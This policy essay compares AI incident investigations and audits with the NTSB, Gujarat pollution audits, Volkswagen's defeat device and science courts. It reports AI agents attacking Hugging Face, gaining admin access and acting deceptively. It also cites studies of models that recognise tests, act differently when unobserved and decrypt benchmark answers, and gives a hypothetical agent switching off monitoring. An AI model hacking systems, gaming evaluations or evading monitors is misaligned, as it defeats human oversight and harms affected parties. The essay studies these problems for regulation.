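OpenAI also assured the researchers that the transcripts were unredacted. They saw no sign of redaction, but had no independent way to check. OpenAI made the copy of the message board on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator access to the system that hosted the board. The researchers think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but can't rule it out.

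The oddest limitation is that the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although it was one of the two models that took part in the attack. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of text), so three people couldn't have read them in six days. Sol wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. It overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The researchers didn't catch Sol lying, but doubt they would have noticed if it had.

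A lawyer trying to discredit the findings in court would probably raise this first. Using a rival company's model for the analysis would have been more neutral, but OpenAI might well refuse to let a competitor's product process its logs.

### Who controlled the text

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The researchers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers had to paraphrase some of the others.

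They did get a useful safeguard. The report opens with a statement about whether OpenAI cut anything important without their agreement on how to describe the gap, and the published statement says it didn't. Readers can use this to judge whether to worry about omissions, and OpenAI can't quietly remove an embarrassing finding without making the statement untrue.

OpenAI sent comments or redactions on four occasions in August. The researchers corrected errors in response and also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. They admit they knew the report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but the admission is serious. Although the researchers weren't paid, an investigator who needs a company's permission for the next investigation has a reason to be lenient.

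OpenAI published its own report, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. The researchers hadn't seen it in advance, and checking it wasn't part of their job. Both reports identify an internal research model as the main driver of the attack, and they differ mostly in what they cover. OpenAI explains why its safeguards failed and says it engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. But *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of the models' own words, so anyone who wants to check why the agents acted as they did has to use the researchers' report.

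The outside investigation also corrected public assumptions about how many agents were involved. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked, while people had previously assumed one or two.

### How air-accident investigators use the manufacturer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air accidents in the United States, has a similar problem. It has a few hundred employees, and they know less about an aircraft than the company that built it.

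The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lets outsiders join an investigation as "parties" if they can supply technical staff it needs. These are usually the manufacturer, the airline and the unions, and the aviation regulator takes part by right. A party can't send a lawyer, and the NTSB doesn't admit anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages. The parties' engineers examine wreckage and recordings in groups that NTSB investigators lead. Once the facts are established, the parties may submit their own view of the cause, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis without them and its board members vote on the probable cause.

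This arrangement was put to a hard test after a USAir Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing all 132 people on board. Boeing argued that the evidence pointed towards the pilots, while the pilots' union blamed the rudder. Boeing took part in the investigation for more than four years, but in 1999 the NTSB rejected its argument and concluded that the rudder had most likely moved in the opposite direction to the pilots' command.

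The manufacturer's engineers can explain a broken part on the spot and start designing a repair long before the final report. But the manufacturer also sees the evidence early, while it may be preparing for lawsuits, and it can steer investigators towards explanations that suit it. The victims' families have no comparable role. RAND researchers who studied the system for the NTSB around 2000 warned that the parties had a conflict of interest in major accidents, and suggested making more use of independent experts, for example from universities.

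The NTSB can punish a party that misbehaves. In June 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to the agency's information about a panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX 9, because Boeing had discussed the investigation with reporters.

Federal law also forbids people to use the NTSB's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. They may use the investigators' separate factual reports, so a widow can show a jury the measurements of the rudder but not the NTSB's conclusion about the cause. She has to pay her own experts to establish the cause again. The rule lets the NTSB name the most likely cause without meeting a court's burden of proof, and it gives companies less reason to dispute the report. It is less clear how much the rule encourages companies to be frank, since the facts they provide can still be used against them.

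### An equivalent for AI

METR published a proposal for AI investigations on 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would first establish what happened, what safeguards were active and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause, for instance by tracing the behaviour to particular training runs, and assess the developer's planned fixes. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, and proposed a narrower one first to release basic facts quickly. The August investigation was roughly this narrower kind.

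METR's proposal doesn't solve the problem of a developer that refuses. A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms and called for "NTSB-level access" with editorial independence. The commenter thought legislators should consider making such investigations compulsory for incidents above a certain severity.

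Under rules like the NTSB's, OpenAI would have supplied engineers and logs and could have submitted its own analysis, but it couldn't have limited the investigation to seven questions or edited the result. Copying the NTSB rule that keeps its reports out of evidence in lawsuits for damages would hurt Hugging Face if it ever sued. The rule might not affect California's case, because the state isn't asking for damages.

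An AI safety board would also need an equivalent of the flight recorders that airliners have to carry, which log events in a known format. OpenAI's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct them from clues such as the output of clock commands. When they tested this method on actions with known times, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. A law requiring timestamped, tamper-resistant logs would be much cheaper than a new agency and would also help every other kind of investigator.

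### Yearly audits in Illinois and optional ones in California

METR's and the NTSB's investigations start after something has gone wrong. Illinois will instead require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says New York had passed a similar requirement in its RAISE Act, but removed it after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit the most significant difference between the Illinois law and its counterparts in California and New York.

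California then passed two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. The table compares SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
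| Who picks the auditor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays? | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the result | The developer, at market rates and under the same restriction |
| What access does the auditor get? | All materials "reasonably necessary", under the developer's security rules | Whatever the developer agrees to |
| Who receives the report? | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state | Not specified |
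| Does the audit bind a regulator or court? | No | No, but a court can consider it as evidence |

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, above all the duty to follow its own safety framework. The auditor doesn't assess whether the framework is any good, so a developer with a weak one can pass. If such an auditor had examined GPT-5.3-Codex, she would have had to choose between OpenAI's reading of the disputed table and the Midas Project's. Her choice wouldn't bind the attorney general, but OpenAI would surely quote a favourable report in its defence.

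It is unclear whether "materials" include the model, so a developer might refuse to let the auditor run her own tests. The developer may also forbid her to copy anything or take notes, and require her to work on its premises. These restrictions protect real secrets. But Wijk and colleagues found the gap in OpenAI's records by drawing random samples and searching long transcripts by computer, which an auditor could hardly do without taking notes.

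Even the state may not see the whole report. The developer sends a redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency-management agency within 30 days. If they ask to see the report, the developer can still redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Yet the Act exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from public-records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected the state to obtain some. The developer must keep the unredacted version for as long as the model is in use plus five years, so the attorney general should be able to subpoena it.

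The version of the bill that the Illinois Senate passed sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit and failing to follow the framework both count as violations. Only the attorney general can sue. A company that expected a very damaging audit might find it cheaper to skip that year's audit and pay the penalty.

California's SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for auditors called "independent verification organizations". These organisations have to show that they can assess AI risks, employ enough technical experts and remain independent of the companies they assess. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending or removing an organisation, for example because of a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report. Each organisation reports yearly to the agency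 and the legislature on its methods and funding, but the law doesn't require it to report what it found at any particular company.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill that gave developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a model that a private organisation had certified. That organisation would in effect have decided the case before anyone sued. Under the final text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. This seems much better, because a judge can give a careful audit much more weight than a superficial one.

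AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it under "registration", which earlier versions called enrolment. In 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the bill covered audits required by other state laws. The audited company would have received the auditor's report, according to LegiPlex, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) says the bill set minimum standards for the work. The public could have reported misconduct by auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost to the state at $5 million to $10 million a year. A register doesn't itself give auditors access to a company or make their conclusions binding, and the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

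Illinois requires audits but does not vet the auditors. California will vet and designate auditing organisations, though developers will not have to hire them for safety audits. A developer could use one of these organisations for its Illinois audit, and would have some reason to if judges trusted them more than other auditors.

On 29 September, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that calls for an external auditor. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company can ignore its auditor's findings.

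### Whether an auditor can be independent of its client

An objection to all these audits is that the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes the result can still hire a different auditor the next year.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Gujarat already licensed the auditors and limited how many years in a row an auditor could work for the same plant.

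A two-year experiment covered 473 industrial plants and randomly put 233 of them under new auditing rules. Auditors were assigned to those plants at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff revisited some of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

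Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did, so the auditors had passed at least 52 of every 59 violators. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the rules mattered more than the auditors' character. Plants under the new rules also polluted about 0.2 standard deviations less, probably because they could no longer count on a false report.

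The experiment is strong evidence against relying on a licence and a ban on long relationships. But it changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment, the central pool and the repeat measurements each contributed to the improvement.

Reputation gives AI auditors some reason to be strict, as a defender of the Illinois law could point out. Their audits are public and prestigious, unlike reports on a dye factory's emissions, which few people read, and an auditor that passed an AI company shortly before a disaster might never work again. But accounting firms also depend on their reputations, and Arthur Andersen still approved Enron's accounts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board that inspects the work of companies' auditors, though it still let companies choose and pay those auditors.

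Auditors' bias toward their clients is a worse problem in AI than in pollution control, because pollution is easy to measure twice, while an AI audit depends on judgment. If two experts can disagree in good faith about whether a framework requires a safeguard, an auditor can favour her client without reporting a false number, and a repeat measurement won't expose her.

Random assignment also works less well when there are few auditors. Hundreds of firms can measure smoke, but only a handful of groups can evaluate the most capable models, and many of them already work with the developers. If a state picked at random among three groups, two of which had recently worked for the developer, the random choice would do little to make the audit more independent. The European Commission will face the same shortage of evaluators when it appoints experts.

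Paying auditors from a central pool looks more practical. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering the Act, so it could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. Auditors would still depend on the developer for access, which affected METR even though it took no payment. A legal right to the records would help, because auditors could come back without needing the developer's goodwill.

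Illinois could also copy the practice of repeating measurements. It would have only a few large developers to cover, so it could have a second team redo part of each audit, such as the check for missing logs. But that team would need the first auditor's working papers and the unredacted report, and the current Act doesn't give the state a clear right to either.

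## Volkswagen's diesel cars and products that recognise a test

In Gujarat, inspectors could catch a false pollution reading by measuring the same plant again, but repeating the official test wouldn't have caught Volkswagen. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised the test and kept the pollution controls working properly until it ended, so they would have passed every time. AI models can often recognise tests too, so the way regulators uncovered Volkswagen's software may be useful to those investigating AI developers.

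### Cars that passed in the laboratory and failed on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, paid West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emit in ordinary driving. European researchers had already found that diesel cars emitted four to seven times the legal limit on the road. The project was cheap. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recall that the university proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

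*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) describes how Thompson, Carder and colleagues put a portable exhaust analyser in three cars and drove them on five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. One car also went from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 km. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator, then ran two of the cars through the official test in its laboratory, where a car drives on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The table gives the results for nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog.

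| Car | On the road, compared with the limit | Official laboratory test (limit about 0.043 g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km |
| C | Within the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

The researchers had checked the cars for faults and compared their portable analyser with the laboratory's instruments. They also started the road tests with warm engines, which should have made the cars look cleaner. Car C showed that a diesel could meet the limit in most real driving.

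But only three cars were tested, and Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from them. Part of the gap also had innocent explanations. Car A emitted up to twice as much while its particle filter was cleaning itself, and on the road A and B each weighed over 150 kg more than was assumed in the laboratory test. Car B met the limit on flat motorway with cruise control on.

The road results didn't prove a violation, because the emissions limit applied to the laboratory test. American rules separately ban "defeat devices", which are, roughly, features that make the pollution controls less effective in normal driving without a good reason. So the dispute was about why the cars polluted more on the road, and the explanation was in software that the manufacturer held.

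The study didn't name the cars, but it cited a paper about a Volkswagen engine for details of car A's exhaust system. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that cars A and B were Volkswagens.

### Sixteen months of explanations

The study is dated 15 May 2014. For more than a year afterwards, Volkswagen told CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that technical problems and unexpected driving conditions had caused the high readings. In December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update that was supposed to fix them.

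CARB started testing updated cars in May 2015 and found that the update helped only a little. Its engineers then modified the official test, keeping the car on the rollers and repeating the second phase over and over, as CARB explained in its letter to Volkswagen that September. Emissions rose as the run went on. Hills, weather and traffic couldn't explain the rise, because the car was in a laboratory. This made most innocent explanations for the gap found in the road tests very hard to believe.

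CARB gave Volkswagen these results on 8 July. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* (2015) reports that in the technical meetings that followed, the company disclosed a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests. A later CARB letter, *Defeat Device Screening Volkswagen Group of America, Inc* (2015), dates the full admission to 3 September. The EPA issued its formal notice of violation on 18 September, and California sent a letter the same day, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen's software had used steering, speed, running time and air pressure to detect whether the car was being tested.

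The EPA's notice gives one more reason for the admission. A carmaker needs a new certificate for each model year before it can sell the cars, and the agencies had made clear that they wouldn't certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until it explained the emissions. Each earlier technical explanation had let Volkswagen keep selling diesels for a few more months, but now it was losing money every week that it failed to give a convincing one. The agencies could withhold the certificate without finding the software or proving that anyone had meant to cheat.

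It is hard to tell how much this pressure mattered compared with the July results, because both came in the same summer and an agency has some reason to credit its own powers. But Volkswagen had faced awkward test results for over a year without admitting anything, so the threat to its sales was probably important.

Withholding approval did nothing about the cars already on the road. Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of the rigged diesels in the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) used a similar power over the repairs, and in January 2016 it rejected the company's first recall plan for the smaller engines. In a statement that day, *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*, CARB chair Mary Nichols accused Volkswagen of trying to deny its lie after regulators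 had caught the company.

### Tests that the company can't predict

In response, the EPA (2015) told all manufacturers on 25 September 2015 that it might add tests under any conditions a driver could reasonably meet in normal use. CARB's slides from 2016 list "random and non-typical test cycles" in the laboratory and more testing on the road.

This soon led to a second case. On 2 November, the EPA accused Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche of putting a defeat device in cars with larger diesel engines, raising emissions to as much as nine times the limit. It alleged that the cars switched to a dirtier mode one second after the first phases of the standard test ended, so a regulator that always stopped testing at that point would have missed the switch.

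An AI regulator can copy some of this fairly easily by writing its own tests and keeping them secret. The European Commission could keep its tests secret by having the provider's logging switched off. But secrecy alone isn't enough, because a model may still detect that it is being tested even if it has never seen that particular test.

### How often AI models recognise a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking.

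Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model's recognition of tests can grow during training. Over one training run, the share of test cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. They also found that recognition affected behaviour. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they believed they were in a test than when they didn't. The effect on behaviour is the most worrying finding, because a model that recognises a test but behaves the same causes no problem for a regulator.

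These models are now old, and the findings from 2026 are more worrying. In January, Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without a lot more work. Anthropic published this in the model's system card. In March, Anthropic described two questions in a web-search test on which the same model had guessed that it was being evaluated, identified the test, and then found and decrypted the answers.

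The percentages are based on what a model writes down, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. It may also write "this could be a test" as a passing guess. The rate also depends heavily on how artificial the test looks, so a model with a rate of 10 percent on one set of tasks isn't necessarily less aware than a model with a rate of 20 percent on another.

### Varying the conditions for a model

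CARB's repeated phase was convincing because it changed so little. A regulator could do the same with an AI model by running two versions of one task that differ only in how much they look like a test. Suppose an agent has to fix a program on a company's network, and can finish faster by switching off the monitoring. In one version, the company is called "Example Corp" and its folders are almost empty. In the other, it has a plausible name and years of routine emails. The regulator runs each version 200 times, and the agent switches off the monitoring twice in the first and 14 times in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100.

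The developer could reply that the emails distracted the agent or made the task harder, much as a carmaker might blame hills for higher emissions on the road. This may be true. The regulator could check by making one change at a time, such as adding the emails but keeping the silly company name. This takes many runs because a model doesn't follow a fixed rule and can give different results under the same conditions. The comparison also works badly if the model takes both versions for tests, because the two rates would then be equally low. A regulator therefore learns less from finding no gap than from finding a large one.

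Researchers can also look for the patterns inside a model that go with the idea of being tested, weaken them, and run the test again. This method had no real equivalent for cars. Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misbehaviour increased somewhat. The Commission's right to inspect and change a running model should let its experts do the same. However, weakening those patterns might also damage something else in the model, so a company could fairly ask the experts to compare the result with the effect of altering unrelated patterns by the same amount.

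The best way for a regulator to check a model's test results would be to compare them with the developer's records of what the model does for customers, much as the university compared the cars' emissions on the road with those in the laboratory. Privacy complicates this comparison, and it can't be made before the model is released.

### Whether approval would work as leverage for AI

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before it releases a general-purpose model. The Commission can restrict a model or take it off the market, but it has to act first and give reasons, whereas a company that needs a certificate has to get it before selling its product. This difference matters when a developer keeps offering plausible explanations that the regulator can't quite disprove.

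An approval requirement would give an AI regulator even more leverage than the EPA had. A car sells for years, but a model may be out of date within months, so a delay would hurt its developer more. The same pressure would also fall on honest developers. Volkswagen could have ended the delay at any time by telling the truth, whereas a developer may not know why its model behaves differently in tests. If the regulator insists on an explanation, that developer might never get approval.

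It would make more sense for the regulator to ask for evidence an honest developer can produce, such as results showing that a safeguard works almost as well when a test looks like real use as when it is obviously a test. The regulator could still refuse approval if the gap between the two results was too large, whatever its cause. It would have to publish the permitted gap in advance. Otherwise, it could hold up any model it disliked by finding one more condition to vary.

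Requiring approval before release would also not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened while OpenAI was testing. To prevent that kind of incident, a rule would have to require approval for dangerous experiments as well as products, and a regulator with a few dozen engineers would struggle to review them all.

### When nobody wrote the rule

The comparison with Volkswagen fails on intent. Someone at Volkswagen wrote instructions for recognising the test, and investigators could find them in the code and ask who had ordered them. The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty* lists three crimes: conspiracy (to defraud the United States, among other things), obstruction of justice, and importing goods by means of false statements. All three are things people did. The software was their tool, and some of the worst conduct was what employees did to hide it.

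A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Even if a developer wants a model to behave well in general, training it until it stops misbehaving on a set of tests may only teach it to behave well in situations that resemble those tests. Investigators would have no line of code to find, and the evidence of what people intended would be in the training data and staff messages. To prove fraud, a prosecutor would need to show that someone knew the good results were misleading and used them anyway.

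It is easier to prove that a company knew its model recognised tests than that it planned for the model to do so. Suppose a developer's own researchers tell its managers that the model breaks the rules seven times as often when it detects no test, and the company then publishes only the good test score and calls the model safe. The company didn't design the model to recognise tests, but its safety claim is deceptive in much the same way as an advertisement that leaves out an important fact. California's Unfair Competition Law wouldn't require proof that the company meant to mislead. OpenAI and Anthropic have been publishing evidence of test recognition, which makes it harder to accuse them of hiding it. Their publications also make it harder for any large developer to claim that it had never heard of the problem, which could help the Commission to prove negligence.

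Legislators could also write a rule that depends less on intent. The ban on defeat devices is a partial precedent, because a regulator enforcing it looks at whether a feature makes the emission controls less effective in normal use and doesn't have to prove a plan to cheat. But the American definition of a defeat device refers to an "element of design", which may not cover behaviour that a model learned in training. An AI law could instead forbid a developer to rely on a safeguard that works much worse in normal use than in tests, whether or not anyone designed it that way.

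Even such a rule would leave room for dispute. Volkswagen and other carmakers accepted that their software was illegal in the United States but claimed that it was allowed in Europe, although the ICCT's *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (2016) found the wording of the US and EU bans nearly identical. Carmakers relied on an exception for protecting the engine. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a broad reading of that exception in December 2020, more than five years after Volkswagen's admission in California.

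## Panels of scientists as judges

It took regulators more than a year to show that Volkswagen's technical explanations were false. Officials and judges who can't assess such claims themselves have to rely on someone who can. Some people have therefore proposed letting scientists decide the disputed facts. Those scientists would have more power than the EU's scientific panel, which can only alert and advise the Commission, or a court-appointed expert in California, who advises a judge.

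### Kantrowitz's science court

In 1967, Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment", which journalists later called the science court. *Science Court* (Jurs 2010) explains that Kantrowitz worried about decisions that mix unsettled science with politics or morals. Governments usually asked a committee of scientists for advice on such decisions, but he thought committee members often had preconceived ideas and weren't accountable to the public.

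Kantrowitz wanted to separate the scientific part of a decision from the political part, and to stop people who argued for a position from also judging it. The institution he proposed would publish its conclusions. In 1975, he added cross-examination and a permanent group of judges to the proposal. The judges would come from fields close to the one in dispute, so they could follow the arguments but would be less likely to have already taken a side.

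A task force that Kantrowitz chaired under President Gerald Ford worked out the details in 1976. Interested groups would apply to argue each side, and the court would choose between them much as a government chooses contractors. After hearing both sides, the judges would publish the uncontested statements, their findings on the contested ones, and a list of points the evidence couldn't settle, but they wouldn't recommend a policy.

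Suppose such a court heard the case of Tarn, the hypothetical provider whose model broke into a test network in 32 of 100 attempts, 14 of them using a password that the testers had left in a file. Both sides would accept those numbers but might disagree about whether the model would have got in without the password. The judges could say that rerunning the test without the file would settle the question. They would probably not rule on whether a better tester could get more than 32 successes. The Commission would still have to decide whether Tarn's promise of safeguards covered a network with a leftover password.

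### Whether facts can be separated from values

More than 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. Barry Casper, one of the plan's main critics, objected that choosing which questions to ask is a political decision. If a court considers only whether a power line's electric field harms people, it never hears the argument that the region doesn't need the line. In an AI case, a court that asks only whether a model can break into a network on its own would ignore how much the model helps a human criminal.

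Kantrowitz answered that scientific advice already contained moral and political judgments, and that people used science as a "smokescreen" for their real reasons. Separating those judgments from the science would at least make them visible. This is a good reason to try, but it doesn't fully answer Casper, because someone still has to choose the questions. Letting each side add questions to the list would help.

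Scientists cannot answer some factual questions. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who discussed this problem in 1972, estimated that measuring the genetic effect of a very small dose of radiation would take about eight billion mice. Whether any tester anywhere could get a model to do something dangerous is a similar question. A science court could say that nobody knows, but someone else would then have to decide how much risk to accept.

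Other critics said that a contest between advocates would reward winning over finding the truth, and confuse a fair hearing with an accurate one. Two advocates who agree on nine points out of ten will spend their time on the tenth, so the public may think that scientists disagree about everything. The task force's report format partly deals with this by listing the agreed points. Kantrowitz also thought that cross-examination would expose weak claims. That is plausible, but it can make a sound claim look weak if the witness is nervous.

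Critics also feared that the court's findings would become official truth and make it harder for scientists with minority views to get research funding. *Proposed Science Court*, an article that defends Kantrowitz's model, replies that a finding would hold only until new evidence appeared. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, called the whole proposal "profoundly naive".

Nobody ever ran the full trial that the task force wanted. According to Jurs, 28 leading scientific organisations had endorsed the proposal by January 1977, but the new Carter administration let it drop. Minnesota's governor suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the utilities and the line's opponents never agreed to one, despite a mediator's months of effort. Kantrowitz said that the threat of a science court had been enough in another case, where it got doctors to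 discuss routine breast X-rays for women under 50 and professional societies then changed their advice. He may be right, but the Minnesota case suggests that a science court needs the power to compel both sides to take part. An AI developer that benefits from uncertainty about its model has little reason to volunteer.

### The aspartame board

The closest real test of the idea was a 1980 hearing on aspartame, an artificial sweetener made by G. D. Searle. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved aspartame in 1974. John Olney, a psychiatrist who had studied how certain amino acids damage animals' brains, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer, objected to the approval. They gave up their right to a formal hearing on condition that the FDA set up a Public Board of Inquiry of three scientists from outside the agency. The FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981) says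 that the agency had never used this procedure before.

The hearing was delayed because FDA investigators found some of Searle's studies questionable. The agency suspended its approval in December 1975, and university pathologists then helped it check the records of 15 studies. They found no problem serious enough to make the studies unusable. The board finally met in January 1980, more than four years after the objectors had agreed to it.

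Olney, Searle and the FDA's Bureau of Foods, which supported approval, all nominated panel members. The acting commissioner chose Walle Nauta, a brain scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Peter Lampert, a pathologist at the University of California, San Diego; and Vernon Young, a nutritional biochemist at MIT. They heard three days of testimony and issued their decision eight months later.

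The FDA asked the panel whether aspartame could cause brain damage and whether it could cause brain tumours in rats. It also asked whether aspartame should be allowed, a question that Kantrowitz would have left to officials. Searle had the burden of showing a "reasonable certainty" in the minds of competent scientists that aspartame was not harmful.

The board agreed with Searle on brain damage. One concern was phenylalanine, an amino acid in aspartame that can cause mental disability if its level in the blood stays too high. An adult would have had to drink about 24 litres of sweetened drink in one sitting to reach even the stricter danger level, meant to protect unborn children.

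The rat studies were harder to interpret. The table shows how many rats in each study had brain tumours, using the commissioner's later count.

| Study | Rats not given the substance | Rats given the substance |
|---|---|---|
| Aspartame from four weeks of age | 1 of 119 (0.8%) | 12 of 313 (3.8%) |
| Aspartame from before birth | 4 of 115 (3.5%) | 5 of 155 (3.2%) |
| A breakdown product of aspartame | 2 of 123 (1.6%) | 3 of 198 (1.5%) |

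Nobody disputed that the breakdown product looked harmless. The argument over the other two studies was mostly about how often untreated rats of this strain get brain tumours. Olney put the rate at 0.15 percent, and the board settled on about 0.7 percent. At that rate, the 313 treated rats in the first study should have had about two tumours, but they had 12. The second study found four tumours among its 115 untreated rats, which had a probability of only about 1 percent at the same rate. The board called that study "bizarre" and disregarded it.

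Searle and the Bureau of Foods argued that the normal rate was higher and that researchers should mainly compare treated rats with untreated rats in the same study. The board sided with Olney. It also thought that tumours in the first study became more common at higher doses and appeared suspiciously early. It concluded that aspartame shouldn't be sold until Searle had done more animal tests.

### Why the commissioner overruled the board

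The board's decision wasn't final. Both sides filed objections, and in July 1981 the new FDA commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, accepted the board's conclusion on brain damage but rejected the one on tumours.

Hayes thought the board had chosen the wrong normal rate of tumours. The board had relied most on two studies with rates of 0.6 and 0.7 percent, but both included rats that had received test substances or irradiated food. Hayes also thought that researchers were more likely to miss a small tumour than to report one that wasn't there, so he trusted low rates less. The National Cancer Institute had found tumours in 8 of 368 untreated rats, or 2.2 percent. Those rats were the same strain as Searle's and came from the same supplier, and one of the laboratories was the same. When Hayes combined the untreated rats from all three of Searle's studies, he got 2.0 percent. If the normal rate is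 2.2 percent, the second study's four tumours no longer look bizarre, since chance would produce at least that many about a quarter of the time.

He also found that the board had wrongly believed that two rats with tumours died at 8 and 16 weeks old, when they had died at about 69 and 76 weeks. The correction removed much of the evidence that the tumours had appeared early.

The link with dose was less clear. Among female rats, a trend as strong as the one observed would arise by chance only 2 to 4 percent of the time, according to two statistical tests. But the result depended heavily on one tumour in a 12-week-old rat, and without that tumour the figures rose to 13 and 15 percent. Hayes thought the tumour had probably started before the rat ate any aspartame. That was a good biological reason to leave it out, but Hayes made that choice after seeing how it affected the result. AI evaluators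 face the same temptation when they decide, after a test, how to score cheating.

Hayes seems to have had the better argument about the normal rate, and he was right about the dates. It is less clear that Searle met its burden of proof. If aspartame had no effect, the untreated group in the first study would have had at most one of the 13 tumours about 9 percent of the time. This calculation combines all doses and both sexes, which Hayes analysed separately. The result is weak evidence that aspartame causes tumours, but it isn't very reassuring when the company has to prove safety. UPI (1987) reported that all three statisticians on a six-member team advising Hayes thought Searle hadn't proved its case.

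So part of the disagreement was about how much doubt was acceptable, which isn't purely a scientific question. The board wanted more tests, while Hayes thought the existing ones were enough. Less than a year earlier, the FDA's *Cyclamate (Cyclamic Acid, Calcium Cyclamate, and Sodium Cyclamate), Commissioner's Decision* (1980) had refused approval to another sweetener because its maker hadn't shown it was safe.

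Hayes also cited a new Japanese study that the board had never seen and the other participants hadn't commented on. He said it only confirmed a conclusion he had reached without it. Still, it would have been fairer to let Olney respond to the study first, much as the EU courts later said that UPS should have seen the Commission's final calculation.

Hayes had been in office for less than three months, and some people suspected political pressure. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration*, a review by the office that audits the US government for Congress, found no evidence of it. But the procedure made such suspicions almost inevitable, because one official could redo work that three scientists had spent months on without having to show that they had made a clear mistake.

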